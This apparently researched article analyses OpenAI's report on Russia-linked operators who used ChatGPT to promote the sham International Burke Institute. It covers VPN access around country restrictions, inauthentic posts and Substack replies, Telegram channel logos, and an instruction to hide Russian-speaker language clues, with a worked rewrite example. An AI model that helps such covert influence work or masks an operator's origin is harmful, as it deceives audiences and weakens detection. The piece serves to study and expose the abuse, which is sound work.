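# How Russia-linked operators used ChatGPT in the International Burke Institute campaign

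## What OpenAI reported in August 2026

On 25 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose users promoted the International Burke Institute (IBI), a self-described "expert community" in Israel. OpenAI said the accounts very likely originated in Russia. Nearly everything publicly known about the campaign's use of ChatGPT comes from this short announcement, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

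OpenAI classed the campaign as a covert influence operation, meaning a deceptive attempt to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. The deception lies in the hidden identity, so the material itself need not be false. This campaign, for example, copied and circulated genuine scholarship. An operator is a person who ran the accounts or wrote the prompts (the instructions a user types into ChatGPT) for the campaign, regardless of who, if anyone, employed them.

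IBI presented itself as an independent think tank with a Tel Aviv address and, according to Ynetnews' *OpenAI exposes Russian influence campaign built around Israel-based think tank*, a founding date of 2025. Its website carried research articles, country reports and a list of hundreds of supposed experts, including the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the linguist Noam Chomsky. Its main product was the Burke Sovereignty Index, which ranked nearly 200 countries by their supposed real independence and which IBI credited to more than 100 experts from 50 countries, as Šlerka (2026) reported in *International Burke Institute* for the Czech investigative outlet investigace.cz. In a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post, IBI said that it published original research and kept an open-access library of scholarly works on sovereignty "with full source attribution". Brandt noted in *The Influence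 Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that IBI listed no founder or leader.

OpenAI had published case studies of Russian operations before. *Operation “Stop News”* (2024) covered accounts that generated text in English, French and Russian for websites and social media accounts, and *Operation “Helgoland Bite”* (2025) covered German-language posts on Telegram and X about that year's German election. OpenAI began the "Stop News" investigation with leads from a threat report by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, whereas in the IBI case it gave information to Meta. OpenAI described the IBI campaign as new and, to the best of its knowledge, previously unreported. It also said it had never disrupted a Russia-linked operation that went to such elaborate lengths, referring chiefly to the think tank and its index.

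### The campaign in outline

The operators wrote their prompts in Russian and asked mainly for social media posts and comments, most of them in English. The results appeared on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. Much of it promoted IBI and linked to its articles. One operator also generated German-language posts for a Telegram channel that criticized Ukraine, the European Union and the German government, and another made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at several countries. The operators told ChatGPT to hide any language clues that would mark them as native Russian speakers. Because OpenAI does not allow access to its models from Russia, they connected through virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user's traffic appear to come from another place.

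According to OpenAI, the operators used ChatGPT to advertise IBI, but its models did not produce the articles or country reports on the institute's website. Many of the articles were copies of real academic writing, sometimes under the wrong author's name, and some other text looked like machine translation from a Slavic language.

Several later accounts blur this. The Insider reported in *Kremlin-linked Israeli “think tank” turns into a boxer-shorts parody* (2026) that OpenAI had found that operators in Russia created the institute's published material with ChatGPT, which is the opposite of what OpenAI wrote. Ynetnews reported that the operators used ChatGPT to draft "comments and articles". According to the summary line above Brandt's otherwise careful analysis, the operation used ChatGPT "to build a credible-looking research institute, complete with papers".

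OpenAI can check a text only against the records of its own models. Its statement rules out ChatGPT as the author of the site, but another company's chatbot could have written it. OpenAI did not say that it had looked for one.

### Timeline

OpenAI gave few dates, and some of the following come from journalists who looked into IBI afterwards.

- **22 February 2025.** Someone registered the domain of IBI's website. OpenAI gave the month and Šlerka the exact day.
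- **July 2025.** The domain still showed nothing but a parking page, the placeholder that a registrar puts on an unused address, as Šlerka found. In the same month IBI became a registered nonprofit organization in Israel, according to The Insider.
- **September 2025 to May 2026.** IBI published the 36 expert-linked articles that OpenAI later took as its sample.
- **17 July 2026.** OpenAI recorded the list of experts that the website was displaying on that day.
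- **25 August 2026.** OpenAI published its report. The French newspaper Le Monde ran a story on IBI the same day, drawing on OpenAI's findings.
- **26 August 2026.** IBI rejected the allegations in a statement directed at Le Monde, which The Jerusalem Post reported.
- **27 August 2026.** Meta announced, in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), that it had removed a network promoting IBI, which it found after reviewing information from OpenAI. (The date comes from Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas*, a statement about a different case in the same report.)
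- **7 October 2026.** Investigace.cz published its investigation in Czech. VSquare, an outlet that covers Central Europe, carried Šlerka's text in English a day later.
- **22 October 2026.** Lyndell and Aronov (2026), in *Write like a 38-year-old Israeli woman*, an investigation for The Insider, used leaked files to describe Russian influence work in Israel. VSquare published an investigation of its own into IBI's promotion that day. Within hours of The Insider's article, someone turned IBI's website into a parody that sold boxer shorts.

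Sources differ slightly on when the site's first articles appeared. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, a report for Fortune magazine, checked archived copies of the site and found nothing published before October 2025, whereas OpenAI's sample begins in September. Šlerka put the start of intensive activity at the end of that summer. The dates may differ because web archives save pages only at intervals, or because a site's operator can put any date on an article.

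A larger gap is that OpenAI did not say when the operators opened their ChatGPT accounts or when they first asked for a post about IBI. All the dates before August 2026 concern the institute or its website. The operators may have used ChatGPT from the time the site began to fill with content, or they may have started months later, once there was something to advertise.

OpenAI's checks became harder to repeat as the site changed. Quiroz-Gutierrez noticed that, within days of the report, an article OpenAI had used as an example of false attribution carried the name of one of its real authors. After the parody replaced the country rankings and the political analysis in October, readers needed archived copies to see what OpenAI had seen.

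### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 sampled articles were copies, and it estimated that the operation's Telegram channels had roughly 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. A patient outsider could have collected both figures. The report's only useful figure for activity inside ChatGPT is that an operator generated logos for a dozen channels.

OpenAI did not give:

- the number of accounts that it banned
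- the text of any prompt
- the models that the operators used
- the number of posts that they generated or published
- the dates of the bans
- the name of any person or Russian agency behind the accounts

The size of the effort is hard to judge because OpenAI did not say how many accounts were in the "cluster". It described the work of one operator and then of "a second operator", so at least two people took part, but it did not say whether there were more. It also gave no count of posts, so nobody can work out what share of IBI's promotion came from ChatGPT rather than from the operators' own writing or other tools.

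OpenAI published screenshots of a LinkedIn post and a Substack comment that the operators had generated, but it did not publish the prompts. The instruction to conceal that the writers were Russian is probably the most revealing detail in the case, and OpenAI only paraphrased it. The company did not say how often the operators gave that instruction. It also did not name the models, so readers cannot tell whether the operators needed the newest one available or could have used a much older one.

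OpenAI said only that the bans were recent, so it is unclear whether the operators were still working when the company examined IBI's website in July, or how long it watched them before closing the accounts.

OpenAI's assessment, "very likely originated in Russia", does not establish whether the operators worked for the Russian state, for a private contractor or on their own account. OpenAI also mentioned online traces of a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented IBI in article submissions and at conferences. It did not name them, and it said it could not determine how they were connected to the institute or to the operators in Russia.

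OpenAI gave no reasons for these omissions. It probably withheld the prompts because other operators could copy them, and exact details of the accounts because they might help this group work out how it was caught. The harm in publishing a simple count of the accounts is less clear. Meta, writing about the same campaign two days later, gave the number of accounts and Pages it had removed and approximate figures for their followers and advertising spending.

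Most facts about the use of ChatGPT therefore rest on OpenAI's account of its own data. Outsiders can compare a copied article with its original, look up a domain's registration, or call a supposed expert and ask about the institute, as Fortune's reporter did, but they cannot verify that ChatGPT produced a particular post, that the prompt was in Russian, or that the user connected through a VPN. Brandt reasonably argues that AI companies should report regularly because they have insight into activity that social media platforms and governments may lack. But outsiders have no second set of records against which to check those reports.

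OpenAI has an interest in showing that ChatGPT played a modest part and that its investigators caught the people responsible, and its report supports both points. Still, the parts that others could check have held up reasonably well. Šlerka's registration date falls in the month OpenAI gave, and the people running IBI's site corrected the author's name on one of the articles OpenAI had singled out. In the passages quoted by The Jerusalem Post and Quiroz-Gutierrez, IBI disputes that it was part of a foreign operation but does not deny that people in Russia used ChatGPT to promote it.

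Meta's report is the closest thing to independent support. Meta started from OpenAI's information but ran its own investigation and also found links to actors in Russia, which strengthens the case for a Russian origin. The report adds little about ChatGPT, because Meta wrote that the network had used AI to create false identities on Instagram without naming the product.

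## How the operators reached ChatGPT from Russia

### OpenAI's restriction on Russia

OpenAI lists the places where it allows people to use ChatGPT on a page called *ChatGPT Supported Countries*. In June 2026 the list had about 200 entries, including Afghanistan, the Holy See and Ukraine ("with certain exceptions"). Russia, Belarus, China and Iran were not on it. OpenAI publishes no separate list of excluded countries, but it says on its page for the API, which software developers use to access its models, that any place missing from the list is unsupported.

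Anyone who connects from an unsupported country, or offers access to others there, risks losing their account. OpenAI warns on another help page, *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, that it blocks customers whose payment method comes from outside the supported countries, so a card from a Russian bank would presumably fail.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) does not mention VPNs or supported countries, but it forbids users to "circumvent any rate limits or restrictions". Using a VPN to get past the country restriction fits that wording, and OpenAI may suspend or close an account for a breach. A customer in Germany who uses a VPN for privacy would not obviously break the terms.

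The operators probably broke other terms too. The terms forbid users from presenting ChatGPT's output as human writing, and the campaign posted some of it under the names of seemingly ordinary people who OpenAI thought were likely fake. OpenAI did not say which rule it applied when it closed the accounts.

### What a VPN changes and what it leaves visible

Every device that connects to a website sends an IP address, a number the site needs to reply. Internet registries hand out these numbers in blocks to internet providers and hosting companies, and commercial databases record the country where each block is in use. A service can look up a visitor's address in these databases to estimate where the visitor is. The result is usually right about the country but much less reliable about the city. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) states that the company uses information like the IP address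 to work out a device's "general area", partly for security purposes such as detecting unusual logins.

With a VPN, the user's device makes an encrypted connection to a server that the VPN company runs, perhaps in the Netherlands. That server forwards the request to ChatGPT from its own address and sends the answer back. If OpenAI looks up that address, it finds a location in the Netherlands. The user's internet provider can see the connection to the VPN server but cannot read what passes through it. OpenAI still receives the prompt in readable form because ChatGPT needs to process it to produce an answer.

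A VPN changes the IP address and whatever OpenAI infers from it, but does not change most of the other data listed in the privacy policy. The last column of this table gives general possibilities, but OpenAI has not disclosed which of these data it used in the IBI case.

| Data that OpenAI collects | Does a VPN change it? | What it might show |
|---|---|---|
| IP address and the general area inferred from it | Yes | The location of the VPN server |
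| Name, contact details and date of birth | No | A link to a country or another account, if the details are genuine |
| Payment details and transaction history | No | The country of a card's issuer |
| Operating system, browser and device identifiers | No | Whether two accounts share a device |
| Time zone | Usually not | The region for which the user has set the device's clock |
| Dates and times of use | No | Working hours, weekends and holidays |
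| Prompts and uploaded files | No | The user's language, task and sometimes employer |

The payment row is empty for free accounts, and OpenAI did not say whether these operators paid. The location check also seems to depend on more than the user's current IP address, because the browser can keep traces of an earlier connection. On its help page about unsupported countries, OpenAI tells travelers that they may still get the unsupported-country error after they return home, and suggests clearing the browser's stored data.

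Most of these clues are ambiguous on their own. For example, Tel Aviv and Moscow keep the same time for about seven months of the year, so during those months an operator's working hours would fit the institute's claimed address as well as they fit Russia. The days of work would be more useful, because many Israelis work on Sundays and most Russian offices are closed. Payment data can also mislead. Meta reported in its *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) that the network promoting IBI had paid for its advertising mostly in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales.

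### Russian-language prompts as evidence

The operators hid their network location from OpenAI and wrote to ChatGPT in Russian. One of them repeatedly asked it for Russian-language summaries of what the campaign's Telegram channels were doing.

The operators may not have been trying very hard to hide from OpenAI when they wrote their prompts in Russian, which was presumably also the easiest way for them to work. OpenAI said they used VPNs to get access to ChatGPT, and anyone in Russia has to get around the restriction on it, even for ordinary uses. The operators clearly did want to deceive the readers of their posts, but those readers would never see the prompts.

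A Russian prompt is weak evidence of an operator's location. Israel, Kazakhstan, Latvia, Germany and Ukraine all have many Russian speakers, and all are on OpenAI's list. Operators in Moscow would almost certainly write their prompts in Russian, but so would a Russian-speaking marketing firm in Riga. The language makes it very unlikely that the operator speaks only English, but it barely helps distinguish Moscow from Riga.

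The prompts alone don't rule out operators in Israel. IBI claimed to be there, and OpenAI found traces of real people there who may have represented it. If Russian-speaking staff in Tel Aviv had written the promotional posts, their prompts could have looked the same.

The requests for summaries are slightly better evidence. The channels addressed audiences in Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye, but somebody wanted the summaries in Russian. This suggests Russian was the group's working language, not just one person's habit. It is still weak evidence of where the group was, since people can work in Russian almost anywhere.

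The subject of a prompt can reveal far more than its language. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a different campaign whose operators asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which revealed how they thought about their own security. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a single account, linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, that gave investigators a view of a large program of covert operations. The IBI operators may have typed something equally revealing, such as a client's name, but if so, OpenAI has not published it.

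### The meaning of "very likely originated in Russia"

OpenAI hedged its claim about Russia only once in the announcement, and elsewhere referred to accounts "originating in Russia" and "ChatGPT users in Russia" without a qualifier. Its wording has also varied between cases. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described accounts "likely originating from China", whereas in its October 2025 report on the "Stop News" operation, OpenAI said without a qualifier that the activity "originated in Russia".

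"Very likely" presumably expresses more confidence than "likely", but the August announcement does not give a probability scale. US intelligence analysts use one on which "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. It seems reasonable to read OpenAI's "very likely" as a chance of at least 80 percent, but OpenAI has not said that it follows this scale.

OpenAI has also not said which signals led it to conclude that the operators were in Russia. The Russian prompts alone can't support that conclusion, for the reasons above. Neither can the VPNs, because people use them in every country. A provider can often recognize a VPN server because its address belongs to a hosting company, but the address doesn't show where the user is. OpenAI's explanation for the VPNs assumes that the operators were in Russia, so it can't be used as evidence of their location.

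The instruction to hide that they were Russian is stronger evidence, but mainly of who the operators were rather than where they were, since a Russian in Riga might want to hide the same thing. To justify "very likely", OpenAI would need more evidence, perhaps from account and device data or the contents of the prompts. Meta, which also linked the campaign to people in Russia, did not describe its evidence either.

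### An Iranian network that used only North American addresses

Meta's report also includes a network whose operators took more care over where they appeared to be. Its 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts addressed audiences in the United States. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. The operators posed as American activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as San Diego and Atlanta.

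According to Meta, the people behind an Iran-linked operation connected exclusively through proxy or hosting addresses in the United States and Canada. A proxy forwards a user's traffic, much as a VPN does, and a hosting address belongs to a data center rather than a home or office. Each connection therefore appeared to come from roughly the region where the invented person supposedly lived. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* reported that this made the Iranian origin harder to detect. Meta still found links to people in Iran through an internal investigation.

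Meta did not explain what the links were. It said more generally that it had identified the networks in its report through behavioral signals, technical indicators and network analysis, which are "difficult to mask entirely, even with AI". Network analysis here means studying the connections between accounts, such as which ones run the same Page.

Five of the report's nine numbered case studies, three about Iranian networks and two about Russian ones, mention proxies. As a further precaution, one of the Russian networks registered accounts with phone numbers from the countries where its invented people supposedly lived, and one of the Iranian networks kept separate devices for its different brands. Meta still traced all five networks to people in Iran or Russia.

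That record shows that hiding an IP address does not reliably protect an operation. It cannot show how often the method works, because Meta can report only the networks it found, not any that used the same proxies and escaped notice.

The Iranian case is only partly comparable to IBI because Meta can see how accounts interact and who manages a Page, whereas OpenAI mainly sees users' prompts and its model's responses. The Iranian operators also chose addresses that matched a cover story. OpenAI did not say which countries the IBI operators' VPN servers were in, so outsiders cannot tell whether those operators tried to appear Israeli or used whatever connection worked. Still, the Iranian case makes OpenAI's claim more plausible in one respect, because it shows that a company can trace users to a country even when none of their visible addresses are in that country.

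### What the restriction achieved

The restriction did not keep the IBI operators out, and it added only a fairly small step, since VPNs are ordinary consumer products. It may also have made it harder for them to pay for a subscription, if they wanted one. The number of other people it turned away is unknown, because someone who gives up at the error message never opens an account for OpenAI to ban.

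The country restriction is more useful as a ground for closing accounts, because OpenAI can act against a user who connects from an unsupported country whatever the posts contain. Many of the operators' requests would look harmless in isolation, since companies ask ChatGPT for LinkedIn posts and logos every day, and OpenAI would have to investigate to determine that they belong to a covert influence operation. But OpenAI still has to establish the user's location, and the VPN makes that harder.

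The policy also makes it harder for investigators to identify operators. If OpenAI allowed access from Russia, some operators might connect directly, and their IP addresses would show that they were there. Under the restriction, everyone in Russia who wants to use ChatGPT has to appear to be elsewhere, so using a VPN does not distinguish an operator from a student. The effect on investigations is probably modest, because a careful operator would hide the address anyway, as the Iranian network did on Meta's platforms.

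A determined group can also return after a ban. The people behind "Stop News" returned to ChatGPT after OpenAI exposed them in October 2024, and OpenAI banned another set of accounts in 2025. OpenAI also found that they had tried to make videos with other companies' AI tools, which a restriction on ChatGPT cannot prevent. OpenAI's privacy policy allows it to keep data from banned accounts to protect its services. It could therefore compare an old account's device or payment details with those of a new one to help recognize people who return.

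Six weeks after the IBI announcement, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described another Russian operation, which the company called "Dark Clark". Its operators targeted Latin America and used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports for an unknown superior. They too used VPNs to reach ChatGPT, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

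## What ChatGPT produced and where it was posted

Unlike the "Dark Clark" operators, the IBI operators used ChatGPT mostly for advertising. OpenAI said they mainly used it to generate social media posts promoting articles on the institute's website. They also generated replies to strangers' posts on Substack, German-language posts for a Telegram channel, logos for a dozen Telegram channels, and Russian-language summaries of those channels' activity. Only the summaries seem to have been for internal use.

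### Two operators

OpenAI described two operators, both of whom generated content about IBI. One also generated the German posts, for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck"). The other made the logos and repeatedly asked for the summaries.

One operator generated posts for Lahme Ente and the other generated its logo, so they probably belonged to the same team, or at least had the same client. The second operator requested logos and summaries covering channels aimed at several countries, and may have been either a coordinator or a junior designer who also had to write up the week's activity.

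OpenAI did not explain how it told the two operators apart. Colleagues can share an account, so either "operator" could be several people. It is also unclear which of them generated the Substack replies, or whether they divided the promotion of IBI by platform or language.

### Posts promoting IBI's articles

OpenAI found the promotional posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Some of the accounts used IBI's name and logo. Others seemed to belong to ordinary users but did little except post IBI articles.

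The everyday users made it look as if strangers had come across IBI's work and thought it worth sharing, which IBI's own accounts could not do. A reader who distrusts an institute's publicity may still click on a link from someone with no obvious stake in the institute.

OpenAI called these users "likely inauthentic". Quiroz-Gutierrez called them "made-up individuals", which is more definite than anything OpenAI published. A real admirer of IBI might also post about little else, but could only have obtained text that an operator in Russia had just generated by copying it from another post. Someone who posted for money, or who worked for IBI, could have received it directly. So if any of these users were real people, they were probably working with the campaign.

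They may have been personas (invented people whom an operation presents online as real), but if so, they were barely developed, because their profiles contained mostly links to IBI. OpenAI did not report that ChatGPT had helped to invent them. Operators in earlier cases had used OpenAI's tools to make up names and biographies for fake accounts, the radio network Michigan Public (2024) reported when the company published its first report on influence operations.

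In a passage that Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted, IBI said that third parties' use of its name or publications is not in itself evidence of cooperation. That is fair for the everyday users, because anyone can post a link, but it is less convincing for the branded accounts. A stranger can copy a logo too, but OpenAI referred to "the official IBI accounts" when it discussed their subscribers. If they were official, someone with access to IBI's accounts was publishing text that operators in Russia had generated. OpenAI did not explain how it determined that they were official. One simple check would have been whether IBI's website linked to them.

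There is little public information about what the promotional posts said. Brandt wrote that the campaign's posts tended to criticize Ukraine, the European Union and other Western governments, and Ynetnews described the material similarly, but OpenAI reported those themes only for Lahme Ente. The posts about IBI may have been bland. An accurate two-sentence summary would have been enough to advertise one of the copied academic articles, such as the one on migration governance. The site's country reports were much more openly political. One compared France under President Macron to a safe that a former Rothschild banker had opened. A post could lead readers to a report like that without making any political claim itself, which would give moderators little reason to remove it.

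### One post from prompt to website

In the caption to its screenshot of a LinkedIn post, OpenAI said that the operation had generated and published the post. The table traces the post from the prompt to IBI's website by combining that caption with OpenAI's general description of the campaign.

| Step | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| An operator writes a prompt | The operators wrote in Russian and connected through VPNs | That this particular prompt was in Russian, and that it included the article or a description of it |
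| ChatGPT returns a text | ChatGPT generated the post. Most of the campaign's generated comments were in English, and the operators asked ChatGPT to hide signs that they were Russian | That the operator published the text without changing it |
| The text appears on an account | The post appeared on LinkedIn | That the person who wrote the prompt also published the post |
| A reader goes to IBI's website | The campaign's posts promoted the site or linked to it | That readers followed the link |

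How the text got from ChatGPT to LinkedIn is the least certain step. OpenAI did not report that the operators had connected ChatGPT to any social media account, so someone probably copied the text by hand or loaded it into scheduling software. The operators may have had the passwords, in which case people in Russia were running accounts in IBI's name, or they may have sent the text to a colleague, who could have been anywhere, including Israel. The published post would look the same in both cases. LinkedIn's login records could help settle the question, although a VPN would obscure the user's location.

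It is also unclear how much of the text the operators wrote themselves. "Generating" a post could mean composing it from an article or translating a draft the operator had written in Russian. Other Russian operations have used ChatGPT in both ways. Accounts tied to Rybar, a pro-Russian media operation, had ChatGPT draft and translate posts, according to Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*. In the "Dark Clark" case, the operators drafted accusations in Russian against Ukraine's honorary consul in Panama and had ChatGPT turn them into polished diplomatic Spanish, according to IsraelInfo's *«Призрачные фабрики мысли» и журналисты-невидимки*. If the IBI operators mostly worked from Russian drafts, ChatGPT contributed little more than fluent English.

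### Replies to strangers on Substack

Substack is a newsletter platform where readers can comment on posts. According to OpenAI, the operators generated replies to real Substack users' posts on a range of topics, and IBI's own account posted them. The replies typically asked people to follow "the IBI channel", which could mean IBI's Substack page or a Telegram channel. OpenAI published a screenshot of one of these comments alongside the LinkedIn post, which advertised IBI directly instead of replying to someone else.

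Replies are useful to a new account because its own posts go mainly to its followers, and it has hardly any. Platforms also recommend posts to other people, but they tend to favor ones that have already drawn a reaction. A reply appears under someone else's post, where that writer's readers can see it, and the writer often gets a notification. Anyone who clicks the commenter's name reaches IBI's page without having searched for the institute. If the writer answers, the exchange also makes IBI look like a normal participant in the discussion.

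The disadvantage of replies is that each has to fit the post above it. An account can publish the same advertisement many times, but identical comments under a hundred unrelated newsletters look like spam. Someone working in a second language might need several minutes to read a post and write a sensible comment, while ChatGPT can produce one in seconds on any subject. It probably saved the operators the most effort per item on these replies.

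The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reported that several earlier networks in OpenAI's 2024 study had generated replies to their own posts, and that none of them attracted much real interaction. Such replies can make a post look popular to someone who has already found it, but they do not bring it to new readers. Replying to strangers at least puts the text in front of an existing audience. OpenAI's findings on the Rybar campaign also suggest that an audience matters more than a supply of text, since Digital Watch reported that the campaign's impact depended more on coordination and the reach of its accounts.

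The method is limited because a writer can delete a comment or block the account, and some newsletters allow only paying subscribers to comment. A request to follow also makes a comment look like advertising, even if the rest is relevant. IBI's official accounts still had few subscribers when OpenAI examined them.

Because the replies appeared under IBI's name, readers could see that the institute was promoting itself, but not that someone in Russia had generated them. OpenAI did not say whether the replies made political arguments, so their only documented purpose was to gain followers.

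### German posts for "Lahme Ente"

OpenAI said that the posts for Lahme Ente routinely criticized Ukraine, the EU and the German government, and argued for better relations with Russia. Two of the channel's recent headlines were "What Is NATO Hiding From Us?" and "Europe's Inevitable Downfall", according to Ynetnews, which cited the German magazine Der Spiegel. It is unclear whether ChatGPT produced those two, because OpenAI linked one operator's German posts to the channel but did not say what share of its content they made up.

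Guseva, Fridman and Grygoryshyn (2023) explained in *Pro-Russian Disinformation and Propaganda in the German Telegram Network* that communication in a Telegram channel goes only from the top down and that the number of followers is unlimited. In a Telegram group, up to 200,000 members can take part in the chat. Channel posts normally carry the channel's name instead of the writer's, and readers cannot reply below them unless the administrators allow it. The operator therefore did not need a convincing German persona for Lahme Ente, only text that read like normal German and took a consistent position.

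Guseva and colleagues also noted that channels can mention each other, share links and forward each other's posts. A forwarded post can reach people who have never heard of the original channel. This gave the operators another way to promote IBI. OpenAI found that some of the dozen channels sometimes posted about the institute or shared its posts, but did not say whether Lahme Ente was one of them.

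The word "sometimes" suggests that promoting IBI was a minor task for these channels. Lahme Ente "routinely" published political criticism, which it could do without a think tank. The people in charge may have wanted to influence German opinion directly and then used some of their channels to help IBI, a newer project. They may also have planned to promote IBI much more heavily once it had a better reputation, but OpenAI published no evidence of such a plan.

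The "Helgoland Bite" operators had also supplied text to a German-language Telegram channel, which OpenAI identified as "Nachhall von Helgoland". The resemblance does not show that the same people ran both channels, because unrelated groups could adopt such a simple method independently.

Lahme Ente was one of many pro-Kremlin channels on German-language Telegram. *Talking points from Moscow*, a joint investigation by The Insider and Novaya Gazeta Europe, found that the network of the Russian broadcaster RT controlled half of all social and political content there. RT's German-language channels began to grow rapidly after Russia launched its full-scale war against Ukraine. Many German-speaking Telegram users were therefore already reading pro-Kremlin material, and a new channel could try to attract them. OpenAI did not connect Lahme Ente to RT.

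### Logos for a dozen Telegram channels

The second operator generated logos for Lahme Ente and the other channels, which focused on Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye. The only other channel OpenAI named was "American Observer", which posed as an American outlet and had a profile written in faulty English. One of the ChatGPT users generated its profile picture.

Telegram shows this picture beside a channel's name in the user's list of chats. The posts usually have no named author, so a new reader has to rely largely on the name and picture to judge the channel. A neat logo can make a channel run by one person look like a publication with a staff. A designer or another image generator could have made a similar picture, so ChatGPT probably only saved the operators some time and money.

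The logos are the only images OpenAI reported from ChatGPT in this case. Brandt wrote that the people behind the campaign often used AI-generated personas, profile photos and videos of people talking to the camera. She did not name the tools, and OpenAI did not say its models had made any of that material.

The logos are evidence of a connection between the channels. A reader in Warsaw would have little reason to associate a Polish channel with one aimed at Türkiye, but OpenAI could see that the same user had requested logos for both. This does not prove that the user controlled the channels, because a freelance designer can make a logo without controlling what the client publishes. However, the second operator also kept asking what the channels were doing, which a freelancer would have little reason to do.

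OpenAI described ChatGPT's part in the political posts on only one of the dozen channels. The text on the others may have come from human writers, another company's chatbot, or ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI did not find.

### Russian-language summaries of the channels

OpenAI did not specify whether the second operator's summaries covered only the posts or also figures such as views and new subscribers. It also did not explain how ChatGPT got the material. The operator could have pasted it in, uploaded a file, or asked ChatGPT to look at the public channels on the web.

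OpenAI did not say what the summaries were for, so any explanation is an inference. The simplest explanation is that the operator wanted to know what the channels contained. Their audiences mostly speak German, English, French, Polish and Turkish, and few people can read all five languages. A summary would also help a coordinator check that each channel was posting regularly and keeping to the agreed themes.

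Another possibility is that the summaries went into reports for a superior or a client. Regular reports would explain why the operator asked repeatedly, and the "Dark Clark" operators used ChatGPT for this kind of work. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes some likely Chinese accounts whose users did the same and also had ChatGPT help design systems for monitoring social media. The IBI operator may likewise have been both monitoring and reporting.

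Reporting seems slightly more likely than private reading, because Telegram has its own translation feature. But a summary of a busy week is much quicker to read than a translation of every post.

Both explanations suggest that other people were involved. An operator who had written all the posts would have little need for a summary, except to show someone else. For Lahme Ente, that person could have been the first operator. But OpenAI did not identify anyone who wrote the political posts for the French, Polish or Turkish channels, so the team was probably larger than the two operators it described.

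## How ChatGPT was used to hide that the writers were Russian

The operators told ChatGPT to hide any language clues that they were Russian. Such clues can include a missing "the" or a proverb translated word for word.

OpenAI did not publish the wording of the instruction. The operators may have asked in general terms for English that would pass as a native speaker's, or listed particular mistakes they wanted to avoid. OpenAI also did not publish any test of whether the instruction worked, such as comparing posts made with and without it or asking a linguist to guess the writers' native language. ChatGPT usually writes fluent English anyway, so the instruction may have made little difference.

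Brandt wrote that AI let the campaign promote IBI in several languages "without the language mistakes that previously gave campaigns away". That is probably true of the posts ChatGPT generated, but the institute's website and at least one of the Telegram channels contained conspicuous mistakes.

### How Russian shows in English

People who write in a second language carry over habits from their first. Russian has no articles, so Russian speakers often leave out "a" and "the" or put them in the wrong place. They may also use the wrong preposition, writing "pay attention on" instead of "pay attention to."

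*RILEC* (2026) describes a collection of more than 18,000 English sentences with errors that reflect the influence of Russian. About a third come from real essays by Russian-speaking students, and the researchers generated the rest artificially. They sorted the errors into five types:

- Expressions copied word for word, such as "every of us", from the Russian *kazhdyy iz nas*.
- The wrong choice between two English words that share one Russian equivalent. A student wrote that a train can "overcome" a distance, because *preodolet'* means both "overcome" and "cover".
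- Tenses used as in Russian, for example "In 1999 the share decreases".
- Russian words in Latin letters, such as "cassa" for a cashier's desk or "stadion" for a stadium.
- Grammatical forms carried over from Russian, such as the plural in "$5 billions".

Four Russian-speaking linguists independently labeled a sample of 500 sentences. Agreement between pairs of linguists ranged from 0.72 to 0.84, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Trained readers can therefore recognize these errors fairly consistently.

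Error-free text can also contain clues to the writer's native language. Russian word endings show who did what to whom, so writers can put the newest information at the end of a sentence. An English sentence with the same word order may be grammatical but sound odd. Idioms also differ, as do the foods, holidays and historical events that writers expect readers to recognize, and a grammar checker won't remove these clues.

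### An invented example

The following sentences are invented and do not come from the campaign. A Russian speaker with moderate English might write:

> Government accepted decision to raise taxes, and in shop even buckwheat became on 20 percents more expensive. They promise us golden mountains, but every of us understands who will pay.

A corrector who fixes only the grammar might produce:

> The government accepted the decision to raise taxes, and in the shop even buckwheat became 20 percent more expensive. They promise us golden mountains, but every one of us understands who will pay.

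A fluent rewrite goes further:

> The government has decided to raise taxes, and even buckwheat now costs 20 percent more. They promise us the moon, but we all know who will end up paying.

| Clue in the draft | Russian pattern behind it | After grammar correction | After a fluent rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing articles | Russian has none | Gone | Gone |
| "on 20 percents" | The preposition *na* before an amount, and a form of "percent" that changes with the number | Gone | Gone |
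| "every of us" | *kazhdyy iz nas* | Gone | Gone |
| "accepted decision" | *prinyat' reshenie*, where the verb can mean "accept" or "take" | Still there | Gone |
| "golden mountains" | *zolotyye gory*, a set phrase for extravagant promises | Still there | Gone |
| Buckwheat as the measure of prices | It is a staple food in Russia | Still there | Still there |

The mention of buckwheat remains because it is part of what the writer wanted to say. An American would more likely have complained about eggs. ChatGPT could replace the buckwheat if asked, but that would change the post's content as well as its language. The mention is also weaker evidence of a Russian writer than it may look, since Ukrainians and Belarusians eat buckwheat too.

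### Identifying a writer's first language by computer

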